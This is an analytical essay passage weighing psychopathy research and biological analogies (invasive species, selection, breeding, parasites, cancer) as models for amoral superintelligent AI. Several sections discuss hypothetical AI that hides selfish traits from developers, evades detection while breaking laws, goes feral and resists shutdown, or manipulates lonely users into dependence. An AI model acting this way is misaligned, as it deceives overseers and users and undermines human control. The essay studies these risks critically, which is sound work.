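Many people would use "psychopath" or "sociopath" for an agent that behaves well only to avoid getting caught, and Byrnes put "ruthless sociopath" in the title of his 2026 essay. He also treats human sociopaths as evidence that intelligence without conscience is possible. Both the label and the argument depend on what psychopaths are like.

### Cleckley's patients and Hare's checklist

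The modern idea of the psychopath comes largely from *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. The patients he described were charming and seemed intelligent, with no delusions and very little anxiety. They also lied readily, felt no remorse, could not love anyone and never followed a life plan. Cleckley thought that psychopaths did not have to be criminals and that most criminals were not psychopaths.

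The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned this picture into a measure, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which he published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. A score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* puts the average person's score at about 4.

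Researchers usually sort most of the checklist's items into two groups. Factor 1 covers how a person feels and deals with others, including superficial charm, lying, manipulation, shallow emotions, and lack of remorse and empathy. Factor 2 covers how the person lives, including impulsiveness, a need for stimulation, a lack of realistic long-term goals, and a record of delinquency. Because Hare developed the checklist in prisons, it gives more weight to crime than Cleckley did.

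The scoring matters for the AI debate because the checklist picks out people with many traits that often go together, rather than people without a conscience, which is only one part of the mixture. Factor 1 has eight items, so a man who had all of these traits in full but planned carefully, kept his job and obeyed the law would score only 16. Another man could reach 30 while scoring zero on any five items, which could include lack of remorse and lack of empathy.

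Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimated that 4.5 percent overall were psychopaths, but the figure in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

| Group of studies | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Used Hare's checklist or a version of it | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
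| Used other measures, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Sampled the general community | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| Sampled university students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Sampled staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |

Other measures give an estimate more than four times as high as Hare's checklist does. Differences in who took part may explain some of that gap, because when Sanz-García and colleagues analysed the measure and the type of sample together, the effect of the measure narrowly missed statistical significance. The high figure for organisations comes from only three samples with 668 people in total. Byrnes's estimate of about 1 percent is close to the checklist figure.

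There may be no correct number of psychopaths, because most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), by Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, applied six definitions to 682 people and found low rates with all of them, but each rate depends on the cutoff used, much as the number of tall people depends on what height counts as tall.

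### Close to an existence proof

In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Byrnes says that high-functioning sociopaths are "something close to an existence proof" that an agent can be highly intelligent and competent without any innate feeling of friendship, compassion or connection. He mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted in 2023 of defrauding his cryptocurrency exchange's customers, and a man he knows who runs research at a major university.

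An existence proof needs only one good case, so it doesn't matter that such people are rare. But Byrnes offers no clinical assessment of either man, and committing an enormous fraud doesn't show that someone has no feeling for anybody. Studies of people whom psychologists have assessed provide better evidence, but they need to show both how much concern for others these people lack and how competent they are.

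Psychologists distinguish working out what another person feels from sharing the feeling. Psychopaths seem to be fairly good at the first. In a 1996 study by James Blair and colleagues, prisoners read short stories in which characters said things they didn't mean, and then explained why the characters had said them. The psychopathic prisoners did as well as the others. Scientific American's *What If We Could Treat Psychopathy in Childhood?* likewise describes people with psychopathy as able to understand other people's perspectives.

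Sharing the feeling is harder to measure, and many researchers rely on bodily reactions. Pupils widen when people see something that affects them emotionally. Burley, Gray and Snowden (2018), in *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy*, tested 82 male offenders with mental disorders. Those with high Factor 1 scores reacted less than the others to unpleasant pictures and angry faces, but normally to pleasant ones. *As Far as the Eye Can See* found no such difference in a group of men and women with psychopathic traits, perhaps because the traits have to be severe before they affect the pupils.

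Psychopathic people who react weakly to others' feelings may still be able to react more strongly. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Regions that are active when people have these experiences themselves were less active in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* similarly reports that psychopathic people produced many kinds of emotional response when researchers asked them to try. It warns against assuming that people who do not respond emotionally are unable to.

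This makes psychopaths a weaker precedent for an agent with no concern at all. They seem to have much of the ordinary human capacity for sympathy, but seldom use it. Someone who can sympathize when asked is different from a program with nothing corresponding to sympathy, even if both treat their victims the same way.

It is also unclear whether psychopaths understand other people perfectly. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high checklist score who knew that his victims were frightened but couldn't see why that was so bad for them. He said he had been scared himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". This somewhat supports topherhunt's suspicion that social understanding depends partly on empathy. The rapist misjudged other people's fear by assuming it was like his own. An AI might avoid this mistake by learning from what millions of people have written about being afraid.

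Researchers also disagree about whether psychopaths understand morality. In a 1995 study, Blair asked psychopathic prisoners to compare moral offences, such as hitting someone, with breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Small children usually treat hitting as wrong even if a teacher allows it. The psychopaths had trouble with the distinction. But Larsen, in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, notes that researchers are increasingly abandoning the idea that psychopaths can't make moral judgements, because later studies suggest that they can. If the later studies are right, many psychopaths may resemble the amoral agent who predicts moral verdicts accurately but isn't moved by them.

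The evidence on competence comes mainly from research on "successful" psychopaths. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton. The ten professions with the highest levels of psychopathic traits included chief executives, lawyers and surgeons, but also priests and chefs. In another survey, managers scored higher than people who didn't manage anyone. Both surveys relied on volunteers' self-reports and measured traits in people who were mostly not psychopaths. Writers on successful psychopathy often attribute this success to fearlessness, confidence and charisma, which people with a conscience can also have.

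Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Hare (2010) used the checklist on 203 managers and executives. Their companies rated the higher scorers as better at communicating and thinking strategically, but worse at managing and working in a team, and said they accomplished less. The higher scorers may have been better at seeming competent than at doing the work.

The research supports the claim that people with very little concern for others can be intelligent and that some of them reach high positions. But it includes no well-studied case of a person who has no concern for anyone and also pursues difficult goals skilfully for decades, so it doesn't prove that such people exist.

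### Bad at getting what they want

Hare describes a man who was on his way to a party when he decided to buy beer and found that he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, badly injuring the attendant. A competent agent would have gone home for the wallet even if it were ruthless enough to hurt the attendant, because a short walk would have got it the beer without the risk of prison.

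The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks such behaviour is typical. In an example of hers that Wonderly cites, a psychopath may plan to become a professional athlete and decide later the same day to become a doctor, without the skills for either. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, the ability to decide what to do. As Wonderly explains Maibom's argument, psychopaths are impulsive, overrate their abilities and persist with behaviour that is going badly, so they are poor at choosing means to their ends and at foreseeing how one plan will affect another.

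Maibom is responding to philosophers who think morality depends on feeling and cite psychopaths as people who reason perfectly but have faulty feelings. If their reasoning is faulty too, philosophers who base morality on reason can offer their own explanation of why psychopaths behave so badly.

The psychologist Joseph Newman devised experiments to find out what goes wrong in psychopaths. In one, published with Mark Patterson and David Kosson in 1987, prisoners played a card game on a computer. On each turn, a player could turn over the next card or stop for good. A winning card earned him a small sum, and a losing card cost him the same amount. The experimenters arranged the pack so that nine of the first ten cards won, then eight of the next ten, and so on, until none of the last ten did. Nobody told the players this, but they could see that they were losing more and more often.

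The best time to stop was after 40 or 50 cards, when a player was 20 wins ahead. Playing on to the 90th card lost him all his winnings, and playing all 100 left him 10 losses down. Psychopathic prisoners played more cards and lost more money than the other prisoners. In another version, the computer displayed a record of recent results and made everyone wait five seconds before choosing again. The psychopaths then did about as well as the other prisoners.

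They could evidently use the information once something interrupted them. Newman's explanation, which he calls response modulation, is that a psychopath pursuing a goal fails to shift his attention to anything outside it, including signs of danger. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues warned prisoners that an electric shock might follow letters of one colour. They measured fear by how hard the men blinked at a sudden noise. When the men had to report the colour, the psychopaths were as afraid as anyone else. When they had to report something else about the letter, the psychopaths showed less fear, even though the warning colour was still visible.

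The theory doesn't explain every result. *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy* describes a study in which Burley and colleagues directed people's attention in different ways, and this made no difference to how psychopathic traits affected their reactions to unpleasant pictures. Whatever causes the card players' fault, an ideal instrumental reasoner would not share it, because it would notice the falling odds and stop without being made to wait.

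### Whether the faults and the callousness come apart

Byrnes accepts that sociopaths have characteristic weaknesses, such as a strong dislike of tedious work that would help their long-term plans. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he sees no deep connection between these weaknesses and the lack of guilt or compassion. He thinks a single cause in the brain produces both, though he admits he can't prove it.

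If Byrnes is right, human psychopaths plan badly and care about nobody because of a single underlying fault, just as a flat battery disables both a car's headlights and its radio. An engineer could easily build a car with a working radio and no headlights, though someone who had studied only cars with flat batteries might think that impossible. On this account, engineers could also build a machine that plans well and cares about nobody.

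The evidence supports his conclusion better than it supports his explanation. He has suggested that the traits share a cause, a generally low level of arousal, which would weaken social feelings and make people bored enough to seek excitement. *As Far as the Eye Can See* did not find low arousal in people with the impulsive, antisocial traits. *A reduction in the pupil’s response to affective sounds in psychopathy* reports that in psychiatric patients who had offended, weak reactions to unpleasant things were associated with Factor 1 but not with Factor 2. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* combined nine studies of 801 male offenders and found a correlation of almost exactly zero between Factor 2 and bodily reactions to threat. If the callous and impulsive traits have different causes, that is another reason to think that one could exist without the other.

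Some findings don't fit this pattern. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* compared primary psychopaths, who feel little anxiety, with secondary psychopaths, who are more anxious. The primary psychopaths learned to fear a signal that predicted a shock, while the secondary psychopaths showed less fear of it. Studies divide psychopaths in different ways, and it isn't clear that they all measure the same fault.

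Kennett and Steve Matthews argue that planning and morality are more closely connected than Byrnes thinks. To keep to a plan for years, a person has to step back from what she wants now and ask whether it gives her a good reason to act. They say this same ability makes people responsive to moral claims, so they doubt that a fully rational amoral agent could exist. Part of their evidence is that children develop self-control and a grasp of moral rules at around the same age. But two abilities can develop at the same age without depending on each other.

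Kennett and Matthews's standard for a rational agent may also be too demanding for the AI debate. A program that schedules work at a chemical plant can keep to a plan for years because it never has an urge to abandon it. It therefore doesn't need human self-control, or whatever moral sense might come with that self-control. Kennett could reply, as a Kantian might about the paperclip maximizer, that the program isn't rational in the full sense, but that wouldn't make it less dangerous to people downstream of the plant.

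### Disorder or strategy

Psychiatrists have generally treated psychopathy as a disorder. In *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021) count a condition as a mental disorder if an internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do and the failure is harmful by the standards of the society. Psychopathy clearly does harm, but some researchers deny that any mechanism has failed.

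In 1995, the psychologist Linda Mealey argued that psychopathy could be a strategy that succeeds only while it is rare. For example, an honest person might gain 10 units a year from dealing with others, while the first few cheats gain 16 because nobody is on guard. As cheats become more common, people grow warier, and each cheat's gain might fall by 2 units for every percentage point they add to their share of the population. If people who gained more also had more children, the share of cheats would settle at 3 percent, where cheats and honest people both gain 10 units. In Maynard Smith's game, hawks remain a minority for a similar reason.

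Mealey thought that some people inherit this strategy and others develop it in harsh circumstances. Pullman and colleagues find little evidence for the second route, but they tested the general idea that psychopathy is an evolved strategy by checking which hand psychopaths prefer. Problems in early brain development make a person less likely to be right-handed, and people with schizophrenia are right-handed less often than healthy people. The same should be true of psychopaths if psychopathy is a disorder of this kind, whereas they should be right-handed about as often as everyone else if it is an evolved strategy.

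The researchers combined 16 comparisons that included 1,818 people. On a scale where 0 means no difference and the figure for schizophrenia is 0.24, the difference was 0.01 for people in the community, 0.09 for offenders and −0.10 for patients in mental health facilities. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the results don't support the disorder theory and give some support to the strategy theory.

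That reading is generous given how little data there is. For people in the community, the confidence interval ran from −0.24 to 0.26, so the true difference could be as large as the one for schizophrenia. The same is true of the patients, and the upper limit for offenders was 0.23. Pullman and colleagues acknowledge that a study with low statistical power can easily miss a real difference.

They also found hints that offenders with high Factor 1 scores were more likely to be right-handed and those with high Factor 2 scores less likely. This would make sense if callousness were a strategy and impulsiveness a sign of damage. But neither result quite reached significance, and the Factor 1 estimate was in the opposite direction before the researchers removed one outlying study.

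Other evidence favours the strategy theory a little more. Pullman and colleagues cite studies in which people with higher psychopathy scores had more children, although people with serious mental disorders usually have fewer. In another study, people with higher scores had experienced fewer complications around birth. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, defend their earlier finding that more psychopathic offenders were less likely to direct violence at genetic relatives, as one would expect if selection had favoured exploiting outsiders. Critics dispute this interpretation. Psychopathy could also be the far end of ordinary variation in personality, rather than a strategy or a failure, with selection neither favouring nor removing it.

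If psychopathy is a disorder, topherhunt's description of the ruthless mind as a rare pathology is accurate for humans, and the psychopath is natural only in the way a hereditary disease is. If psychopathy is an evolved strategy, it is natural in the way a cat's hunting is, and a psychopath may be healthy by a biologist's standards, though a follower of Foot could still call him defective. Even then, Mealey's account implies that psychopathy could never be the normal human condition, because cheats do well only when most people are honest.

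Neither answer is much evidence about what is natural for a machine. If Byrnes is right, a ruthless AI would lack concern for people because its objective left them out, not because it was a damaged version of a kind machine. Its ruthlessness also would not depend on being rare, and a company could run a million copies of the AI.

### The label on a machine

The word "psychopath" fits the agent that Byrnes fears in two important ways. The agent would be indifferent to people's suffering except where it affected its plans, and it could be charming when charm was useful. Someone who learns that a colleague is a psychopath stops treating his friendliness as evidence that he cares. The same caution would be sensible with an AI whose developers had trained it to please its users.

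But the word also suggests impulsiveness and a craving for excitement, which could lead people to watch for the wrong signs. Psychopaths often give themselves away by boasting, picking fights or growing bored with their own schemes. A patient planner would do none of this, and it would also respond differently to punishment. Newman's card players kept playing as their losses mounted, whereas the program at the chemical plant would respond to every penalty, even if its only response was to hide the pipe.

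A paperclip maximizer wouldn't have to enjoy anything, whereas people usually imagine a psychopath enjoying himself at other people's expense. Byrnes encourages that picture in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* when he writes about what would be "selfishly beneficial" to the AI. But a paperclip maximizer would destroy itself if that led to more paperclips, so it is selfish only in the sense that it serves its own goal and not anyone else's.

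The word also implies that something is missing. People say that a psychopath lacks a conscience because they expect humans to have one, just as they would say that a man lacks an arm but not that a snake does. Calling a machine a psychopath can therefore suggest that it has a normal, kind mind underneath that treatment might restore. Whether an AI has anything like that to restore depends on how its developers built it. It is more reasonable to hope so for a system that learned from human writing than for one that learned only from reward.

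The label "sociopath" may even make Byrnes's claim seem less plausible than it is, because it would be very strange to expect a future AI to have all the traits on Hare's checklist. Byrnes's argument requires only that the AI plans well and gives no intrinsic weight to what happens to people. "Indifferent" describes that agent more accurately than "sociopath".

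## Comparing amoral agents to species, parasites and cancers

Comparing an indifferent AI to a weed, a parasite or a tumour avoids some of the false expectations that come with the word "psychopath", because nobody expects a weed to enjoy crowding out the flowers. But people also use these comparisons to argue that, because AI resembles a living thing in some ways, it will behave like that thing in others.

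### What an analogy has to show

In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the earth does, get their light from it and, in several cases, spin on an axis. He thought it reasonable to infer that they might also have living creatures. The likenesses were real, but none of them produces life. The planets differ from the earth in ways that matter much more to life, such as temperature and liquid water.

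Someone who argues by analogy has to identify a feature that the two things share, show that it causes the feature they want to infer, and check for differences that would stop it from having that effect. Carbon monoxide kills mice because it binds to the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in their blood. That is good evidence that it will kill people, who look nothing like mice but also have haemoglobin. It is much weaker evidence that it will kill Antarctic icefish, which have no haemoglobin.

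### Invaders

The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. In the snake's native Australia and New Guinea, birds have lived alongside it for a very long time. Guam's birds had no defences against such a predator, and few animals on the island ate the snake.

In *On green*, Carlsmith observes that the usual fears about AI sound much like the standard definition of an invasive species, which is one that arrives from elsewhere, multiplies and harms its new surroundings. An AI that fills the universe with copies of one thing reminds him of the monocultures that invasive species often create.

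The comparison passes the first two tests. Like the snake, an AI could have abilities that nothing around it had developed defences against. Courts and passwords, for instance, were designed for offenders who act at human speed and can't make a thousand copies of themselves. On Guam, this kind of mismatch caused the damage without any malice or great intelligence on the snake's part. The main difference is that nobody examined the snake before it arrived, whereas developers can test an AI and keep it off the market. This makes the harm easier to prevent if they look for it.

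Carlsmith adds that humans are an invasive species too, and the worry is that AIs "will invade harder". Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the world's mammals by weight, which supports calling humans invasive. But humans have consciences, so a newcomer can overrun a place without being amoral. The comparison is about the newcomer's power and the poor defences of those already there, so it would apply to a fairly decent AI as well as to a ruthless one.

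It is also unclear what people who fear an AI invasion want to protect. Carlsmith points out that a world of many rival machines, each maximizing a different kind of office supply, would be a varied but disappointing ecosystem. Writers on AI risk have not traditionally valued the existing ecosystem for its own sake. He suggests they should perhaps value it more, and that the wish to stop AIs from killing everyone already has something in common with protecting the creatures that live in a place.

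Ecologists disagree about how much a species' origin should matter. In 2011, Mark Davis and 18 colleagues urged conservationists to judge species by their effects. Tamarisk shrubs in the western United States use about as much water as native trees do, and an endangered bird nests in them, yet people had spent decades trying to remove them because they were thought to use too much water. The mountain pine beetle, which has killed vast numbers of North American trees, is native. In a reply, 141 scientists objected that few conservationists oppose foreign species as such, and warned that some newcomers do little harm for decades before they spread.

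Both points apply to AI. Being new or artificial doesn't make a machine harmful, any more than being new to an area makes a shrub harmful, so calling AI "invasive" can't show that it is harmful. But a few years without apparent harm would be weak evidence that it is harmless, especially if its abilities were still growing.

### Selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AIs to become harmful through competition. The argument he published in 2023 has roughly four steps:

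1. Natural selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer successors because of those traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970.
2. AI systems meet all three conditions. They differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and companies copy and imitate the most successful.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. It favours kindness mainly between relatives or between partners who need each other, and a very capable AI would be neither to people.
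4. So unless people hold competition in check, the most influential AIs will be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behavior that spreads one's own kind at the expense of others, intentionally or not. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner. An AI that takes over someone's job also counts as selfish.

He imagines companies telling their AI agents to obey the law, and less scrupulous companies telling theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. Suppose that law-breaking agents start as 1 percent of those in use, and that each time companies replace their agents, each law-breaker leaves 5 percent more copies than each of the others. The ratio of law-breakers to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round,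 so after 95 rounds they are the majority, even if nobody intended that.

Byrnes traces ruthlessness to the search for plans inside a single system, while Hendrycks traces it to competition between systems, which could make ruthless AIs common even if the first ones were kind. Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on agents being single-minded. He thinks a paperclip maximizer would lose out to rivals without such a senseless obsession. He fears that humans will gradually become a displaced, second-class species.

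### Breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They object to the third step because the conditions are broad enough to cover very different processes.

The comparison draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" in which evolving populations can be placed. Each dimension measures how closely a population resembles the standard examples of natural selection in one respect. One dimension is how accurately the members copy themselves, and another is how far their success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Wild animals with many small inherited variations are near the corner that represents the standard examples. Empires are far from that corner because, although they grow at their neighbours' expense, they don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also far from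 it because they spread without mutating.

AI is also far from the standard cases of evolution. A wild animal inherits its genes from its parents, but AI developers borrow ideas from any competitor whose methods they can discover. Developers also often redesign large parts of a system at once, while evolution mostly makes small changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose which systems to copy. They therefore compare AI to domestic animals, whose reproduction humans control.

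Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, so they meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do. But breeders have kept aggressive dogs from breeding, and most dogs are gentle with people. Selection favours traits that help an animal reproduce, and under a breeder those depend on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders have wanted fighting dogs, and an army that selected AIs for killing would be domesticating them too.

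Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He doubts that developers choose as freely as dog breeders, because a company that puts safety first may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation.

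The airline example works because the passengers who choose an airline also bear the risk of flying on it. The chemical plant described earlier delivers its customers' orders on time, but its solvent reaches a town downstream. Competition for customers would do little for that town unless regulators or courts made the plant pay. The outcome therefore depends partly on who has a say in the selection. If only people who profit from AI agents choose them, the result may be closer to Hendrycks's prediction, even though every choice is deliberate.

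Breeders can also select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich concede that developers understand the inner workings of AI poorly, but point out that farmers bred plants successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They mention that potato breeding sometimes produced poisonous plants. American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps, in 1967 and withdrew it about three years later because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

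A clever AI might work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its other traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But concealment can evolve without any intent to deceive. In paddy fields where farmers weed by hand, one variety of barnyard grass has come to look so much like young rice that the weeders miss it. Although the farmers were intelligent and knew what they wanted, they favoured the weeds that resembled rice by removing every weed they recognised.

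The same thing could happen to the law-breaking agents. If companies noticed and scrapped a tenth of them in every round, the growth factor would fall to 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and their numbers would shrink. If one variety hid its crimes so well that companies scrapped only one in a hundred, its factor would be about 1.04 and it would spread. Unlike an AI, the grass seeds itself, so developers who can check a system more thoroughly before copying it have a better chance than the farmers did.

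In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, Boudry (2025) admits that breeding has left domestic animals with much of their wild nature. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at slaughter. He thinks AI developers should aim for something more like the cow in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten and recommends its own best cuts. In his view, even this cow is too much like an animal, because an AI needn't have any life goals to give up.

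That may be right for an AI built from nothing, which has no equivalent of a dog's wolf ancestry. LLMs are a harder case because they start from human writing. In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry accepts that they can slip into behaviour equivalent to lying and manipulation however hard developers try to remove it. He attributes this to role-play without stable goals behind it. An LLM may be more like a dog than he wants AI to be, keeping old habits despite its training.

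Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, AIs that go feral as domestic animals do when they escape human control over their breeding. If AIs copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing time, the two philosophers would expect the survivors to seek dominance and resist shutdown. Boudry compares such an AI to a hardy weed and thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AIs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test but did not go feral in this sense, because OpenAI still decided which models to train and release.

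Boudry and Friederich add that an escaped superintelligence might plan its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Hendrycks's argument wouldn't apply in that case, but people would be no safer if the superintelligence didn't care about them.

Friederich was initially more worried about AI than his co-author, Boudry. After writing the paper, he worried less about evolution making AIs selfish but no less about other dangers. Boudry came to take the evolutionary danger more seriously.

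### Bees, plankton and horses

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls the position of humans beside a superintelligence "the gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that AI may become the new "alpha predator". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable in which sparrows decide to raise an owl as a helper, and only one or two ask how they will tame it.

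Boudry thinks such stories project the rivalries of evolved creatures onto machines that have no reason to share them. This is a fair objection to Harari's predator, but it doesn't work against Russell's gorillas, because people mostly endanger gorillas by clearing forests and hunting for meat, and few want to dominate them. An AI could likewise endanger people without wanting to dominate them, if it had other uses for the land.

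A different reply to Bostrom is that he picked an unusually alarming pair of animals. Unequal species often settle into one of three arrangements that are not catastrophic for the weaker one:

- In mutualism, each benefits from the other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch. In one study, the wolves succeeded in 67 percent of their attempts on rodents among the monkeys and 25 percent elsewhere.
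- In conflict avoidance, each could hurt the other but finds it cheaper to stay away. Swimmers who see jellyfish usually leave the water, and nobody is trying to exterminate jellyfish.
- In indifference, the stronger pays the weaker no attention. Most people never think about plankton.

Optimists add that greater ability needn't change these proportions. A superintelligence could destroy people more easily, but it could also more easily avoid them or cooperate with them, perhaps in new ways. The AI researcher Katja Grace has suggested that humans don't trade with ants, which could do useful work in small spaces, mainly because humans can't talk to them. An AI could talk to people.

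But counting species in this way is misleading, because most of the pairs we can observe today are ones in which both species survived. After humans first reached Australia and the Americas, most of the large animals there died out, probably in large part because of hunting, though the climate may have contributed. The proportions also change as a species becomes more powerful. People with stone axes could leave nearly all of a forest standing even if they were indifferent to it, but an equally indifferent logging company would cut down much more.

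Mutualism depends on the stronger party still needing the weaker. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, which people fed, sheltered and bred because they pulled ploughs and carts. By 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them, only about 3 million were left. Nobody hated horses, and there would be fewer today if many people hadn't loved them.

These examples support the conclusion that a strong, indifferent agent will leave a weaker one alone if it has no use for what the weaker one needs, and will look after the weaker one while it is useful and hard to replace. The plankton example doesn't show which of these conditions an AI would meet. Unlike plankton, which had no part in deciding how powerful humans would become, people can decide what to build.

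### Parasites and tumours

A parasite lives off its host, harming it, and can't easily live without it. This dependence can favour killing the host slowly, as it did with the myxoma virus, but it doesn't make the parasite kind. It also favours parasites that control their host's behaviour. The lancet liver fluke, which needs to get from an ant into a grazing animal, invades the ant's brain and makes it climb a blade of grass and hold on until a sheep eats it. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers bring it as much food as they would bring a brood.

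AIs depend on people too, at least for now. People build the chips, run the power stations and decide which systems to keep. An amoral AI would therefore have a practical reason to keep people alive and an equally good reason to influence them. It might encourage lonely users to feel that they couldn't bear to lose it. A cuckoo chick illustrates this danger better than a predator does, because warblers feed it willingly.

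The comparison with a parasite holds only while the AI depends on people. A fluke can't invent a way to do without sheep, but an AI might help to build factories that ran without people. Natural selection also took a very long time to produce the fluke's way of manipulating ants, and the fluke understands nothing about them, whereas an AI could learn to manipulate people from their books.

Unlike parasites, cancer starts inside the body. Athena Aktipis and colleagues (2015) describe an animal's body as a cooperative society of cells and cancer as cheating within it. They identify five kinds of cooperation that keep the body going: cells limit their division, die when they are damaged, share resources, divide up the work and look after their shared surroundings. Cancer cells instead multiply without limit, survive when they should die, take more than their share of nutrients, stop doing their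 jobs and damage the tissue around them. Aktipis and her colleagues found cancer or something like it on nearly every branch of multicellular life.

They take this as a sign that a body must always police its cells to keep them cooperating. If the same is true of other systems whose parts can multiply, it matters for companies that run thousands of copies of an AI. A few defective copies could do serious damage if they could use shared resources to make more of themselves, even if nearly all the others behaved well. But biology also shows that policing can improve. Elephants have far more cells than humans, yet they don't seem to get more cancer. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while humans have one.

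A tumour is a poor model for an agent that plans, because it usually dies with the body it destroys. Selection inside the body favours cells that divide faster now, even if this later kills the body. A few cancers outlive their hosts without any planning, such as one that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other. A competent planner would foresee the danger and avoid destroying the body until it could survive without it.

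The biologist Michael Levin describes cancer differently. He thinks groups of cells pursue goals that no single cell has, such as building a leg of the right size and shape and repairing it after an injury. The cells coordinate partly through electrical signals. If a cell loses contact with its neighbours, its goals shrink to those of a single-celled creature, which are to feed, divide and move to better conditions. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one. It treats the rest of the body as its surroundings because its "self" has become smaller.

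His laboratory has some evidence that contact matters. In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin gave frog embryos a human gene that promotes cancer, and some of the tadpoles developed tumour-like growths. When they also added ion channels that changed the cells' voltage, fewer growths appeared, although the cancer gene was still active. The experiment shows that electrical conditions affect tumours, but not that cells have goals, since a biologist could describe the result entirely in terms of chemistry.

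Levin's account fits the scheduling program at the chemical plant, since the program's goals did not include the town. His remedy is to reconnect the cancer cell to its neighbours, and some people might hope to widen an AI's concerns in a similar way. But a paperclip maximizer has no machinery for cooperation to reconnect. A cancer cell still has most of that machinery, which it inherited from cells that cooperated for hundreds of millions of years.

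### Goals, motives and selfish genes

All of these comparisons use words for goals and motives to describe things that may have neither. The philosopher Mary Midgley thought this was a serious mistake. In a 1979 review of the ideas in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), she wrote that genes "cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". Selfishness is a fault of character, so only something with a character can be selfish.

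Dawkins replied in 1981 that he had defined "selfish" by the effects of behavior. In his sense, a thing is selfish if its behavior increases its own chances of survival at the expense of another's, whatever it feels, if anything. His theory also allows selfish genes to build unselfish animals, since a gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives, as Hamilton had shown.

The definition is legitimate, but Midgley also feared that readers would confuse the technical meaning with the ordinary one. Dawkins had done this himself in his book when he urged people to teach their children generosity "because we are born selfish", a claim that doesn't follow from anything about genes. In the 2006 edition, he called the phrase misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence.

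Hendrycks's argument can mislead in a similar way. If an AI is selfish whenever it spreads at someone else's expense, a harmless translation program that puts a translator out of work is selfish. Competition may well produce many AIs like that, but his frightening conclusion requires AIs that deceive people and resist their control. Calling AIs selfish in this sense doesn't show that they would do either, so he needs a further argument about what competition rewards. His example of agents that avoid getting caught supplies part of that argument.

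Boudry and Friederich suggest that talk of selfish genes explains more when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting. The mouse's t haplotype, for example, spreads while harming the mice that carry it. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes trick people into copying them by growing floppy ears isn't false, but it adds nothing, because everyone already knows that breeders like floppy ears.

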